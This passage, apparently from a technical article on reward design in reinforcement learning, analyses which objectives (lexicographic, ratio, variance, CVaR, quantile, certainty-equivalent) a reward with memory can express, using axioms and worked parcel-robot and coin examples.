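Continuity fails too. Let D be ½LR + ½RR, which meets the constraint with an expected r₁ of 0, so that A ≻ D ≻ LL. A mixture pA + (1−p)LL has an expected r₂ of −(1−p), which is negative unless p = 1. It is therefore worse than D for every p below 1, and at p = 1 it is A itself, which is better than D. No p makes the two equally good. (Bowling and colleagues use RR as the worst of the three options, but by their own payoffs RR meets the constraint. The argument works with LL in its place.)

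The mixture ½LL + ½RR achieves an expected r₁ of 0.5, the largest the constraint allows. Replacing the constraint with a penalty and optimising r₁ + λr₂ cannot single out this mixture for any λ. A mixture maximises an average score only if each of its components has the highest score, which here requires λ = ½ and gives LL, RL and RR a score of ½ each. The mixture is then optimal, but so is "always LL", which breaks the constraint. A reward with memory has the same problem, because any f that makes the mixture optimal also makes LL optimal.

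### Strict priorities

Some goals, such as *lexicographic* ones, satisfy independence but violate continuity. A lexicographic goal ranks options by one quantity and uses a second only to break ties. For example, the parcel robot's owner might want the smallest possible chance of hitting a pedestrian and, among equally safe policies, the largest chance that Ann gets the parcel.

For this owner, a safe delivery to Ann is better than a safe delivery to Bob, which is better than a collision. Any chance of a collision, however small, makes the delivery to Ann worse than the safe delivery to Bob, so continuity fails. Independence holds because mixing each of two options with R, with weight p on the original option, multiplies every difference between them by p. The first nonzero difference decides the ranking, and its sign doesn't change.

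Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence exactly when one can represent them by giving each outcome a list of scores, averaging each score separately, and comparing the lists of averages lexicographically. The theorem does not specify how long the list must be. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on this theorem by adding an axiom called Safety First. An option is safe if it has no chance of producing one particular outcome, and the axiom ranks every safe option above every unsafe one. If continuity still holds among the safe options, two scores are enough.

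Shakerinava and colleagues also extend Hausner's theorem to sequences of events. Each event then has a list of rewards, and a matrix replaces the discount factor. They find that the best policies keep many convenient properties of ordinary reinforcement learning, which constrained problems lose.

Lexicographic goals are just beyond what a linear objective can express. The chance of a collision and the chance that Ann gets the parcel are both linear in the trajectory distribution, so with memory a reward can express each one, but no single reward ranks policies by collision risk first and delivery to Ann second. Say the robot gets 1 for a delivery to Ann, 0 for a delivery to Bob and −999 for a collision. A policy that risks a collision with probability ε and otherwise delivers to Ann has an expected return of 1 − 1000ε, which beats a safe delivery to Bob whenever ε is below 0.001. A larger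 penalty lowers this threshold but does not remove it. A large penalty may still be good enough in practice, for instance if every policy available to the robot has either no collision risk or a risk above the threshold.

A nonlinear function would not help either. Subramani and colleagues point out that real numbers cannot represent some lexicographic rankings. In the robot example, each level of collision risk would need its own interval of values to fit Ann's different chances. There are uncountably many levels of risk, but the number line can hold only countably many separate intervals.

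### Which distributions the axioms compare

The theorem as stated applies to someone who compares all distributions over trajectories. Bowling and colleagues choose this setting because they think of a goal as coming before any particular environment limits what can happen. But a designer working with one environment may have no opinion about distributions that no policy can produce. For example, if the environment picks the starting room at random, no policy can make every run start on the left.

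The theorem also holds for some sets smaller than the set of all distributions. In 1953 Israel Herstein and John Milnor proved a version for any *mixture set*, a set that contains every mixture of its members and in which mixtures combine as probabilities do. Shakerinava and colleagues credit them with this generalisation. The theorem therefore applies within a single environment if every mixture of realisable distributions is also realisable.

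For history-dependent policies this is true. Let π produce P and let σ produce Q, and write P(h) and Q(h) for the probabilities that their runs begin with the history h. The following policy ρ produces pP + (1−p)Q:

ρ(a | h) = [p P(h) π(a | h) + (1−p) Q(h) σ(a | h)] / [p P(h) + (1−p) Q(h)]

If the denominator is 0, no run reaches h, and ρ can do anything there. The formula comes from considering an agent that tosses a biased coin at the start and then follows π or σ for the whole run. At h, ρ weights each policy by the probability, given h, that the coin chose it. It therefore produces the same trajectory distribution as the coin-tossing agent without storing the outcome of the toss.

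The proof is by induction on the length of the history. If ρ reaches h with probability pP(h) + (1−p)Q(h), multiplying by ρ(a | h) cancels the denominator and leaves the correct probability for h followed by a. The next state then has the same conditional distribution under all three policies, so the probabilities are also correct for the next history.

Let π press red with probability 0.8 in each room and σ with probability 0.2, and take p = ½. In the left room, ρ presses red half the time. A first press of red makes it 80% likely that the coin chose π, so ρ presses red again with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After a first press of blue, ρ presses red with probability 0.32.

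| Trajectory | π | σ | Even mixture, from ρ | Fair coin in each room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red–red | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| red–blue | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| blue–red | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| blue–blue | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

Both π and σ are stationary, but no stationary policy produces their mixture. The only candidate flips a fair coin in each room, which gives the distribution in the last column instead. So the distributions that stationary policies can realise are in general not closed under mixing.

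With history-dependent policies and finitely many trajectories, the four axioms on realisable distributions again give a linear objective Σ P(τ) f(τ). More choices of the score f now represent the same preferences, because the agent cannot change the environment's probabilities. For example, if the starting room is random, adding 5 to the score of every trajectory that starts on the left changes no comparison between policies. For uncountably many trajectories, as with endless runs, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point to a further axiom, the sure-thing principle, which requires P to be at least as good as Q if every trajectory that P might yield is at least as good as Q.

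Subramani and colleagues state the theorem for all distributions over a finite set of trajectories, although the rest of their paper considers only stationary policies. In an environment with a single room and two presses, a stationary policy is determined by the probability x of pressing red. Mixing the trajectory distributions from two different stationary policies never gives the distribution of another stationary policy, so a ranking of stationary policies alone cannot violate independence. Such a ranking can still be nonlinear. For example, a designer could rank the policies with x = ¼ and x = ¾ above all others, but the average of any trajectory score is a quadratic function of x, which cannot have separate peaks at those two values. The conflict with independence appears only when the designer also has to rank the mixtures that history-dependent policies produce.

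Restricting the set of policies can also make an objective expressible as a reward. In this environment, the variance of a single press is x(1−x), and the probability that the two presses differ is 2x(1−x). A reward of 1 when the presses differ therefore ranks stationary policies by variance. This no longer holds when policies can depend on history, because an agent that always presses red and then blue gets the full reward even though each press has zero variance.

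Subramani and colleagues warn that their comparisons of ways to specify objectives may change when policies can depend on history. Their negative results still hold, because a method that cannot express a ranking of stationary policies also cannot express that ranking as part of a larger one. But some of their positive results fail. For stationary policies, orderings of occupancy measures can express everything that reward machines can. With history-dependent policies, a reward machine can give different returns to two policies with the same occupancy measure, such as the agent that always repeats its first random colour and the one that always switches.

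## Three senses of recovering an objective

So far, a reward has counted as recovering an objective only if it ranks all policies as the objective does. A designer could ask for more than this or settle for less, and the limit on what memory can express moves with the demand. There are three natural demands:

- Equal values: the expected return of every policy π equals J(π).
- Equal ranking: the expected return puts all policies in the same order as J.
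- Same best policy: in one given environment, every policy that maximises the expected return also maximises J.

If runs have a fixed number of steps and J depends only on the trajectory distribution, only linear objectives can meet the demand for equal values, because the expected return is linear in that distribution. Equal values matter when someone uses the number directly, for instance as the price they would pay for a gamble. Choosing between policies requires only that their order be preserved.

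### Rescaling

If J(π) = φ(L(π)), where L is linear and φ is strictly increasing, then J and L rank policies identically, so a reward whose expected return is L recovers the ranking of J. Conversely, if some expected return L ranks policies as J does, then J is a strictly increasing function of L, because policies with equal L have equal J and a higher L always comes with a higher J. Skalse and Abate prove a related result for Markov rewards and objectives that combine several expected returns. If any single reward gives the right ranking, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

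A well-known example is the exponential certainty equivalent,

C(π) = (1/β) log E[exp(βG)],

where G is the return and β is a number other than 0. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that is exactly as good as a gamble. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, trace this one to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson. A negative β describes an agent that avoids risk and a positive β one that seeks it. For small β, the formula is close to E[G] + (β/2) Var(G).

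Their survey compares a 5% chance of 1,000 with a sure 50. Both have a mean of 50, but with β = −0.001 the gamble has a certainty equivalent of only about 32. The gamble is a mixture of a sure 1,000 and a sure 0, whose certainty equivalents are 1,000 and 0, so a linear objective would have to assign it 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 rather than about 32.

A reward can still reproduce the ranking, because the logarithm is strictly increasing and the expectation inside it is linear in the trajectory distribution. For positive β, the designer scores each trajectory by f(τ) = exp(βG(τ)). For negative β, dividing by β reverses the order, so the score is −exp(βG(τ)). A reward that tracks the running total can produce either score. But no reward can in general reproduce the mean-variance ranking that the formula approximates.

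The same method works for any certainty equivalent of the form u⁻¹(E[u(G)]) with u strictly increasing. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2015) applies it to an agent that cannot see the full state, whose memory must then hold a joint probability distribution over the hidden state and the cost so far. The exponential case is simpler. *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (2020) cites a proof by Müller that, apart from the plain average, the exponential form is the only certainty equivalent that is a monetary risk measure. Adding a sure amount to every outcome raises the value of such a measure by that amount. If rewards are undiscounted, the agent's best next action therefore does not depend on what it has already collected, although the reward that expresses the objective does.

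A Markov reward would not be enough here. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards have the same discount factor of at least 0.5, and their returns put all conceivable trajectories in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The exponential of a return does not have this form unless the return is the same on every trajectory. They note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where a Markov reward can transform the return in any way. Storing the whole history turns every environment into such a tree.

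### A test for failure

The certainty equivalent of a mixture can differ from the average of its policies' certainty equivalents, yet the ranking is still recoverable, so rankings need a different test. A ranking is not recoverable if two policies of equal value have a mixture with a different value. If J were φ(L), equal J would mean equal L, so the mixture would have the same L and therefore the same J.

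Kim and colleagues' example with two average totals fails this test because a fair coin toss between two equally good actions scores higher than either action alone, and no rescaling can change that.

An objective can pass the test even if no reward produces its ranking. For example, the threshold objective equals 1 if Ann's chance q of getting the parcel is at least ½ and 0 otherwise. It passes because any mixture of two policies of equal value also has that value. However, no reward produces its ranking, because the objective is increasing in q but not strictly increasing.

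### The best policy in one environment

Recovering only the same best policy is much easier. Skalse and Abate show that for any stationary deterministic policy, there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal. The reward is 0 for the action the policy prescribes in the current state and −1 for every other action. If memory is added to the state, the same construction works for a deterministic policy that depends on history. Any other policy that earns the maximum of 0 must take the same actions after every history it can reach, so it has the same trajectory distribution.

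A reward can therefore meet this demand exactly when some deterministic policy maximises J. The condition is necessary because every reward on histories has a deterministic policy among its best ones, namely one that takes an action with the highest expected return after each history. The threshold objective passes because a reward for reaching Ann makes q = 1 the only best policy. Low variance also passes, with q = 0 or q = 1. Entropy fails because only the fair coin toss maximises it.

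*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy et al., 2021) applies this argument to objectives defined on occupancy measures. It proves that, for some convex minimisation objectives, no stationary reward has exactly the same set of optimal occupancy measures. Its example is negative entropy, which may have no deterministic optimum.

A reward can still make a random optimum one of several best policies. Let P* be the best realisable distribution under an objective J that is differentiable there, and score each trajectory by the gradient of J,

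f*(τ) = ∂J/∂P(τ), evaluated at P*.

Moving a small fraction ε of the probability from P* to another realisable distribution Q changes J by about

ε Σ (Q(τ) − P*(τ)) f*(τ).

The result is a mixture of P* and Q, so some history-dependent policy produces it, and it cannot be better than P*. The sum is therefore never positive, so P* has the highest possible average of f*. But if P* is a mixture of other realisable distributions, each of them must have that same average.

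This matters most for concave objectives, under which a mixture scores at least the weighted average of its components' scores. Suppose the robot can give the parcel to Ann, give it to Bob or lose it, and let J = log P(Ann) + log P(Bob). The best policy gives the parcel to each person with probability ½. At that policy, the gradient of J is 2 for Ann, 2 for Bob and 0 for losing the parcel. Using these values as rewards correctly discourages losing the parcel, but always giving it to Ann earns the same expected reward as the best policy, even though J is then −∞.

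If Ann and Bob are the only outcomes and the objective is entropy, the gradient is −log P(τ) − 1, using natural logarithms. At the optimum this is about −0.31 for both trajectories, so the reward is constant and every policy is optimal under it.

### Local utility functions

Economists call the gradient of an objective at a distribution a local utility function. Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, showed that much of expected utility theory holds whenever preferences are smooth, even if they violate independence. Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, explains the idea through ordinary calculus. Just as a smooth curve looks straight from close up, a smooth objective looks linear near any one distribution, so it ranks small changes there as the average of some score would.

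For entropy in the parcel example, the scores depend on the current value of q:

| Current q | Score for Ann | Score for Bob | Best policy under these scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 0.39 | −0.71 | always Ann |
| ½ | −0.31 | −0.31 | every policy |
| ¾ | −0.71 | 0.39 | always Bob |

At q = ¾, the scores predict that lowering q to 0.74 will raise the entropy by 0.0110, and the true increase is 0.0107. They also predict that lowering q to 0 will raise it by 0.82, but it falls by 0.56. Some learning methods therefore recompute the scores as the policy changes.

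A linear objective has the same local utility function at every distribution. Rescaling the objective with a smooth, strictly increasing function whose slope is never zero only multiplies the scores by a positive factor that can vary with the distribution, so the scores favour the same policies at every distribution. Entropy lacks this property, since its scores favour Ann at q = ¼ and Bob at q = ¾.

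Local scores can still support general conclusions. Machina shows that a person dislikes every mean-preserving increase in risk if and only if all their local utility functions are concave. An economist can therefore describe attitudes to risk without finding one score that works everywhere, but a designer who wants a single fixed reward needs such a score.

### Ratio objectives

Some objectives are a ratio of two averages, J = E[f]/E[g], with g always positive. For example, the number of parcels a robot delivers per hour over many trips is the expected number of parcels per trip divided by the expected hours per trip. Suppose the robot can make a short trip A or a long trip B, and always breaks down on a third route, R.

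| Option | Expected parcels | Expected hours | Parcels per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ½A + ½B | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| ½A + ½R | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| ½B + ½R | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

A is better than B, but an even mixture of B and R is better than an even mixture of A and R. This violates independence, so no reward recovers the ranking. The reversal happens because a one-hour breakdown takes up half of the robot's time when it alternates with short trips, but only a fifth when it alternates with long ones.

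The test for failure nevertheless does not rule out ratio objectives. The ratio for the mixture pP + (1−p)Q is a weighted average of the ratios for P and Q, with weights proportional to pE_P[g] and (1−p)E_Q[g], so it always lies between them. If the two ratios are equal, the mixture has the same ratio.

This property is an axiom called *betweenness*. It requires a mixture of two options to rank strictly between them when one is better, and to be as good as either when they are equally good. Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, credits the axiom to Chew and uses it in place of independence.

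The difference between the two axioms can be seen geometrically. A distribution has ratio v exactly when E[f − vg] = 0. This equation is linear in the probabilities, so the set of equally good distributions is flat, but its direction depends on v. In a triangle with corners A, B and R, the line for two parcels per hour runs from B to ⅔A + ⅓R, and the line for 1.5 runs from ½A + ½R to 3/7 B + 4/7 R. Independence would require these lines to be parallel, but they are not.

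Dekel proves that betweenness, together with order, continuity and monotonicity, implies a structure like this. Each value level v has its own score u(τ, v), and the value of a distribution is the v at which its average score equals v. Expected utility is the special case in which the same score can be used at every level.

No reward recovers the ranking of policies by a ratio, but a reward can recover the best policy. If v* is the highest achievable ratio, then E[f − v*g] is 0 for policies that achieve it and negative for all others. In the example v* is 3, and the score "parcels minus three times hours" gives 0 to A, −4 to B and −3 to R, so A is correctly the only best option. But the score ranks the breakdown (R) above the long trip (B), even though the long trip delivers eight parcels.

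### Why researchers compare rankings

Skalse and Abate demand the right ranking mainly because of mistakes like this. In complex environments such as robotics, a learning algorithm usually cannot find the best policy, so the reward has to order the imperfect policies that the algorithm might produce. For a robot that never learned to make trip A, the score above would favor breaking down over trip B. Skalse and Abate also regard making one desired policy optimal as a rather trivial requirement for stationary deterministic policies, because some reward always meets it. A designer who rewards exactly the actions of the best policy must already know that policy, and using the ratio score requires knowing v*.

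Subramani and colleagues also cite imperfect training as a reason to compare methods by how they rank policies, and they give two more. A ranking contains more information than a division into acceptable and unacceptable policies, so it reveals every difference between methods that the division would. Using rankings also keeps the problem close to the decision-theory question of what preferences a utility function can represent.

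However, the ranking requirement is strict, because a reward fails it by misordering a single pair of terrible policies, even if no learner would ever choose between them. Skalse and Abate suggest studying how much an agent loses when a Markov reward only approximates a goal, which would separate harmless failures from serious ones. A reward that ranks policies correctly can still be hard to learn from. With β = 0.1, the exponential score of a run with a return of 1,000 is about 10⁴³, and one such run would outweigh all the others in an average.

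### When every objective is recoverable

The limit also depends on which policies the designer wants to compare. Suppose the starting state is fixed, the environment has no randomness, and the designer compares only deterministic policies. Each policy then produces one trajectory with probability 1. Let f(τ) be the value of J when τ has probability 1. For every policy in the comparison, J(π) = Σ P^π(τ) f(τ), because only one trajectory in the sum has nonzero probability. A reward with memory therefore meets all three demands for any function of the trajectory distribution, even a nonlinear one.

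For many goals this success is trivial. If the parcel robot can only choose "always Ann" or "always Bob", the entropy is 0 either way, and a constant reward reproduces it exactly. This doesn't help an owner who wanted unpredictable deliveries, because the comparison leaves out every policy that would provide them.

Randomness in the environment is enough to restore the limit. Suppose it rains on half of all days and the robot sees the weather before choosing a recipient. There are four deterministic policies: always Ann, always Bob, Ann in rain and Bob in sunshine, and the reverse. An owner who wants equal chances ranks the two weather-dependent policies above the other two. But an even mixture of "always Ann" and "always Bob" has the same trajectory distribution as an even mixture of the two weather-dependent policies, because each combination of weather and recipient has probability ¼ in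 both. The two pairs therefore have the same average expected return under any reward, so no reward can rank both weather-dependent policies above the other two.

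## Variance and other measures of risk

Someone who cares about risk wants more from a policy than a high average return. An investor may accept a smaller average gain if it is steadier. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a process that deposits material on a surface, where the engineer wants as much material as possible but also wants the finished components to be alike. The usual measure of spread is the variance of the return G:

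Var(G) = E[G²] − (E[G])²

The first term is linear in the trajectory distribution, because each trajectory has a fixed value of G². The second is the square of a linear quantity. It multiplies the probabilities of pairs of trajectories, so no score of single trajectories can produce it, although a score of two independent runs could. The effect shows up in mixtures. If P and Q have mean returns m and n, then

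Var(pP + (1−p)Q) = p Var(P) + (1−p) Var(Q) + p(1−p)(m − n)².

The last term is the departure from linearity, and it is zero when the two means are equal. Some researchers have used this to avoid the problem. Xia and Yu (2025) explain in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* that minimising variance only among policies that already have the highest mean is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

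### A coin and a choice

Bowling and colleagues describe a small problem in which a coin flip first gives the agent a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the designer wants to maximise J = E[G] − 3 Var(G).

| Policy | Possible returns | Mean | Variance | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the opposite of the coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always pick 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
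| Always pick 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Copy the coin | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Picking the opposite of the coin is best for any penalty above 2, but the agent must remember the coin to do it. Without memory, the agent can do no better than "always pick 1", even if it randomises. Picking the opposite is also rather odd, because after a coin worth 1 the agent turns down a free reward. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn of this behaviour, in which an agent that has been unexpectedly lucky seeks losses to keep the variance small.

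Bowling and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a violation of temporal γ-indifference, their fifth axiom, and say that state augmentation can overcome it. Augmentation does overcome it when the goal is only to specify the best policy. If the state records the coin's outcome, a reward of 1 for picking the opposite outcome and 0 otherwise makes the right policy the only optimal one.

However, J also violates independence, and memory cannot fix that violation. A sure return of 1 has J = 1 and a sure return of 0 has J = 0, so the sure 1 is better. Mixing each half-and-half with a sure 0 turns the first into a fair gamble between 0 and 1, with mean 0.5, variance 0.25 and J = −0.25. The second is still a sure 0, with J = 0, so the order has reversed.

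Linearity also fails in the coin problem, although no policy there guarantees a return of 0. An even mixture of "pick the opposite" and "always pick 1" returns 1 with probability ¾ and 2 with probability ¼. Its mean is 1.25 and its variance is 0.1875, so J = 0.6875, which is lower than for either component. A linear objective cannot rank a mixture below both of its components, so no reward on histories recovers this ranking.

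### Replacing the mean with a target

Xia and Yu explain how a reward can find the best policy without recovering the ranking. They use the identity

Var(G) = min over b of E[(G − b)²],

where the minimum occurs at b = E[G]. In the coin problem this gives

J(π) = max over b of E[G − 3(G − b)²].

For a fixed target b, the expectation on the right is a linear objective that scores each trajectory by G − 3(G − b)². The next table compares J with the linear objectives for two targets.

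| Policy | True J | Target b = 1 | Target b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the opposite | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Always pick 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Even mixture of these two | 0.6875 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always pick 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −3.25 |
| Copy the coin | −2 | −2 | −2.75 |

The target b = 1 is the mean return of the best policy, and it leads to the right choice. Setting b to the best policy's mean return works in general because the linear objective then gives that policy its true value and every other policy at most its true value. The best policy therefore comes first, and any policy that ties with it must be equally good under J. But the rest of the ranking can be wrong. In the table, b = 1 places the even mixture above "always pick 1", although the even mixture has a lower true J.

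To use this method, a designer must know the best policy's mean return in advance, and that mean depends on the environment. If the agent also receives a guaranteed 10 at the start, every J rises by 10 and the ranking of policies stays the same. But with b still at 1, returns of 10, 11 and 12 score −233, −289 and −351, so the agent will always pick 0.

Xia and Yu's algorithm searches for the target by alternately finding the best policy for the current target and moving the target to that policy's mean. Finding that policy is an ordinary problem once the state includes the target minus the rewards collected so far. The algorithm always converges, but it may stop at a local optimum. If it starts from "always pick 1" in the coin problem, it sets b = 1.5. "Always pick 1" is also the best policy for that target, so the algorithm stops at 0.75 instead of 1.

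The algorithm provably finds the global optimum if states and actions vary continuously over convex sets and both the next state and the reward depend linearly on them. A standard investment problem meets these conditions. With a starting wealth of 1, four periods and three risky assets, the algorithm reached the same target of 10.1 from each of five starting points between 2 and 20. In an inventory problem, it found only local optima.

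The same identity appears in *Minimizing Volatility* (2026), which studies long-run variance. The paper solves an ordinary average-cost problem for each fixed target and then chooses among the targets.

*Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies a different kind of variance, steady-state variance, which measures how much single-step rewards vary in the long run. If rewards alternate deterministically between 0 and 1, this variance is 0.25, but the total return has zero variance. Results about one kind of variance therefore need not apply to the other. Xia and Yu note that memoryless deterministic policies can be optimal for steady-state variance, whereas the coin problem requires memory.

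### Which risk criteria are linear

Variance is one of many measures of risk. The table sorts the common criteria by whether a reward with memory can recover their rankings.

| Criterion | Linear? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of the return, E[u(G)] | Yes | Each trajectory has the fixed score u(G) |
| Probability that the return exceeds a fixed threshold | Yes | The score is 1 above the threshold and 0 otherwise |
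| Expected squared distance from a fixed target | Yes | The target does not depend on the policy |
| Exponential certainty equivalent | After rescaling | It is an increasing function of an expected utility |
| Variance, standard deviation | No | A sure 0 and a sure 1 have no spread, but their mixture does |
| Mean minus a multiple of variance | No | A mixture can be worse than both its components |
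| Sharpe ratio (mean divided by standard deviation) | No | Mixing two policies with equal ratios can lower the ratio |
| Quantile | No | Mixing can reverse a preference |
| Conditional value at risk | No | Mixing can reverse a preference |

The first row covers the standard economic model of risk aversion, which applies a concave function u to the return. Whether a gamble is worth taking may then depend on how much the agent already has. A Markov reward therefore generally can't express this objective, as Skalse and Abate show, but a reward that also depends on the running total can.

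Ranking options by a quantile, such as the median, can give the reverse order once both options are mixed with the same outcome. The median of a return is the smallest value x such that the return is at most x with probability at least 0.5. Suppose option A always pays 1, and option B pays 2 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Their medians are 1 and 2, so B ranks higher. Now suppose that each option is replaced by a sure 0 with probability 0.25. A still pays 1 with probability 0.75, so its median stays at 1. B now pays 2 with probability only 0.45, so its median falls to 0 and A ranks higher.

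Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction τ of outcomes. Pires, Rowland and colleagues show in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) that CVaR violates independence with τ = ½. A sure 0 has a CVaR of 0 and a fair gamble between −1 and 2 has a CVaR of −1, so the sure 0 is preferred. When each is mixed evenly with a sure 2, the first still has a CVaR of 0, because its worst half is all zeros. The gamble now yields −1 only a quarter of the time, so its worst half averages 0.5 and the preference reverses.

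As with variance, a fixed number b makes CVaR linear:

CVaR(G) = max over b of { b − E[max(b − G, 0)] / τ }

For each threshold b, the designer penalises the shortfall of the return below b. This penalty scores single trajectories, so by the same argument as for the mean-variance objective, a reward with the right b has the right optimal policies. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses this form and stores the threshold minus the rewards so far in the state. It notes that the expected shortfall is linear in the action probabilities for every fixed starting threshold. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) describes an alternative for CVaR in which the extra state variable is the risk level instead of the running total.

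A similar method finds the best policy for a quantile. If b is the highest τ-quantile that any policy achieves, then giving a reward of 1 when the return is at least b makes a policy optimal only if it achieves that quantile. The agent needs a running total here too. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) describes a method in which the agent compares this total with a table of values to decide which quantile to aim for next.

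Seeking risk can be harder to express than avoiding it. Pires and colleagues also consider the average of the *best* fraction τ of outcomes, which suits a search for new algorithms or designs, where failures do little harm and one exceptional result is valuable. Suppose τ = ½ and one action gives 10 with probability ¼ and otherwise 0, while another always gives 4. The best half of outcomes averages 5 for the first action and 4 for the second. An agent that takes the second action a third of the time gets 10 with probability 1/6 and 4 with probability 1/3, so its best half averages 6. Randomising is strictly better than always taking either action, so no reward can single out the best policies.

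### Random choices and computational difficulty

Mannor and Tsitsiklis find that random choices can also help an agent that wants to avoid variance, depending on how the designer states the goal. If the designer subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, some deterministic policy is always among the best, because mixing can only add variance. Random choices can help if the designer sets a limit on the variance instead. In their example, the agent should maximise its mean reward while keeping the variance at or below ½. Action a always gives a reward of 0, and action b gives a reward with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.

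The only deterministic policy that stays within the limit is "always a", which has a mean of 0. An agent that chooses b with probability p has a mean of p and a variance of 2p − p², so it can raise p to about 0.29 before exceeding the limit. No reward can express even the best policy here, because every reward has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic.

They also compare what agents can achieve with different kinds of memory. One of their examples resembles the coin problem, except that the agent can decline the coin and take 0, and the variance must be zero. An agent without memory has to decline, while one that remembers the running total can guarantee a return of 1. Remembering more than the total can also help a deterministic agent, which can use an irrelevant earlier event as a source of randomness, but it doesn't help an agent that is allowed to randomise.

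Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that deciding whether any policy meets given limits on mean and variance is NP-hard, so no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof encodes the problem of choosing a plus or minus sign for each number in a list so that the total is 0. With probability ½, the run ends at once with a return of 0. Otherwise, the agent passes through a series of states, each with its own number, and chooses whether to add or subtract that number. The policy has zero variance only if this total is also 0. This is possible with the numbers 3, 5 and 8, because 3 + 5 − 8 = 0, but not with 3, 5 and 9. No fast general method is known for long lists of large numbers.

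The problem in this proof is hard because the number of possible running totals can double at every step, so an agent that stores the total may need an enormous state space. Nonlinearity is not the cause. Half of all runs return 0, so the variance is zero exactly when E[G²] is zero, and E[G²] is linear in the trajectory distribution. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the size of the rewards, which is practical when the rewards are small whole numbers. If the agent does not store a running total, the problem remains hard even when every reward is −1, 0 or 1.

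### Dynamic programming with a running total

Dynamic programming finds a policy by working backwards from the end of the run and choosing the best action in each state. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) consider the case where there is no discounting and the state includes no memory. They find that, among objectives that vary continuously with the return distribution, dynamic programming can exactly optimise only the mean, the exponential utilities, and objectives that rank distributions in the same way as one of these.

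The proof relies on two properties that such an objective must have. The first is a form of independence, which is needed because the next state is random and the algorithm must choose an action in each possible state separately. The second is that adding the same amount to every outcome must not reverse a preference, which is needed because the algorithm chooses later actions without knowing how much reward the agent will have collected by then.

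The expected square root of the return has the first property but not the second. An agent that has collected no reward should prefer a sure 4, which scores 2, to an even chance of 0 or 10, which scores about 1.58. If it has already collected 10, the sure 4 scores √14 ≈ 3.74 and the gamble about 3.82, so it should gamble. Adding a running total of reward to the state lets the agent choose correctly in both cases. Quantiles lack the first property, and adding a running total does not change that.

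Marthe and colleagues also show that the restriction remains when the algorithm tracks the full distribution of returns from every state, as distributional reinforcement learning does. They mention that adding the accumulated reward to the state allows further objectives without contradicting their theorem, but requires much more computation.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) traces this form of memory to work on CVaR by Bäuerle and Ott in 2011, which later researchers extended to expected utilities and other risk measures. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) calls it the established route for objectives that apply a risk measure to the total return. Pires and colleagues give the most general account. They call the memory *stock* and update it by

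cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + rₜ₊₁)/γ.

The designer chooses the initial stock c₀. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple, without discounting, and the objective is to end with a stock as close to 0 as possible. The agent then collects exactly three apples if c₀ is −3 and two if c₀ is −2.

Pires and colleagues then ask which objectives dynamic programming can optimise if it tracks the distribution of returns for each combination of state and stock. They state three conditions:

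- Indifference to mixtures: if one set of return distributions is at least as good as another from every starting state and stock, it is also at least as good when the start is random.
- Indifference to γ: multiplying all returns by the discount factor never reverses a preference.
- Lipschitz continuity: a small shift in the return distribution changes the objective by at most a fixed multiple of the size of the shift.

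For runs of limited length, the first two conditions are sufficient. They are also necessary for a general guarantee, since if either fails, the method picks a worse policy in some environment. For endless discounted runs, the guarantee also relies on the third condition, though whether it is strictly necessary is an open question. In one example of what can go wrong, any positive return scores 1. The agent can put off collecting a reward at each step without lowering its score, so it may never collect it.

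The first condition is a weak form of independence, so these results largely agree with the linearity limit. Pires and colleagues prove that a reward based on state and stock can reproduce an objective only if the objective is an expected utility and is indifferent to γ. Their reward is much like the telescoping reward of Bowling and colleagues. The objective must be indifferent to γ because this memory does not record the time and so cannot always correct for discounting. Pires and colleagues suspect that a different memory would remove this requirement.

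CVaR fails the first condition, but their method still maximises it by setting the initial stock to −b and searching over a grid of values for b, which turns CVaR into an expected utility.

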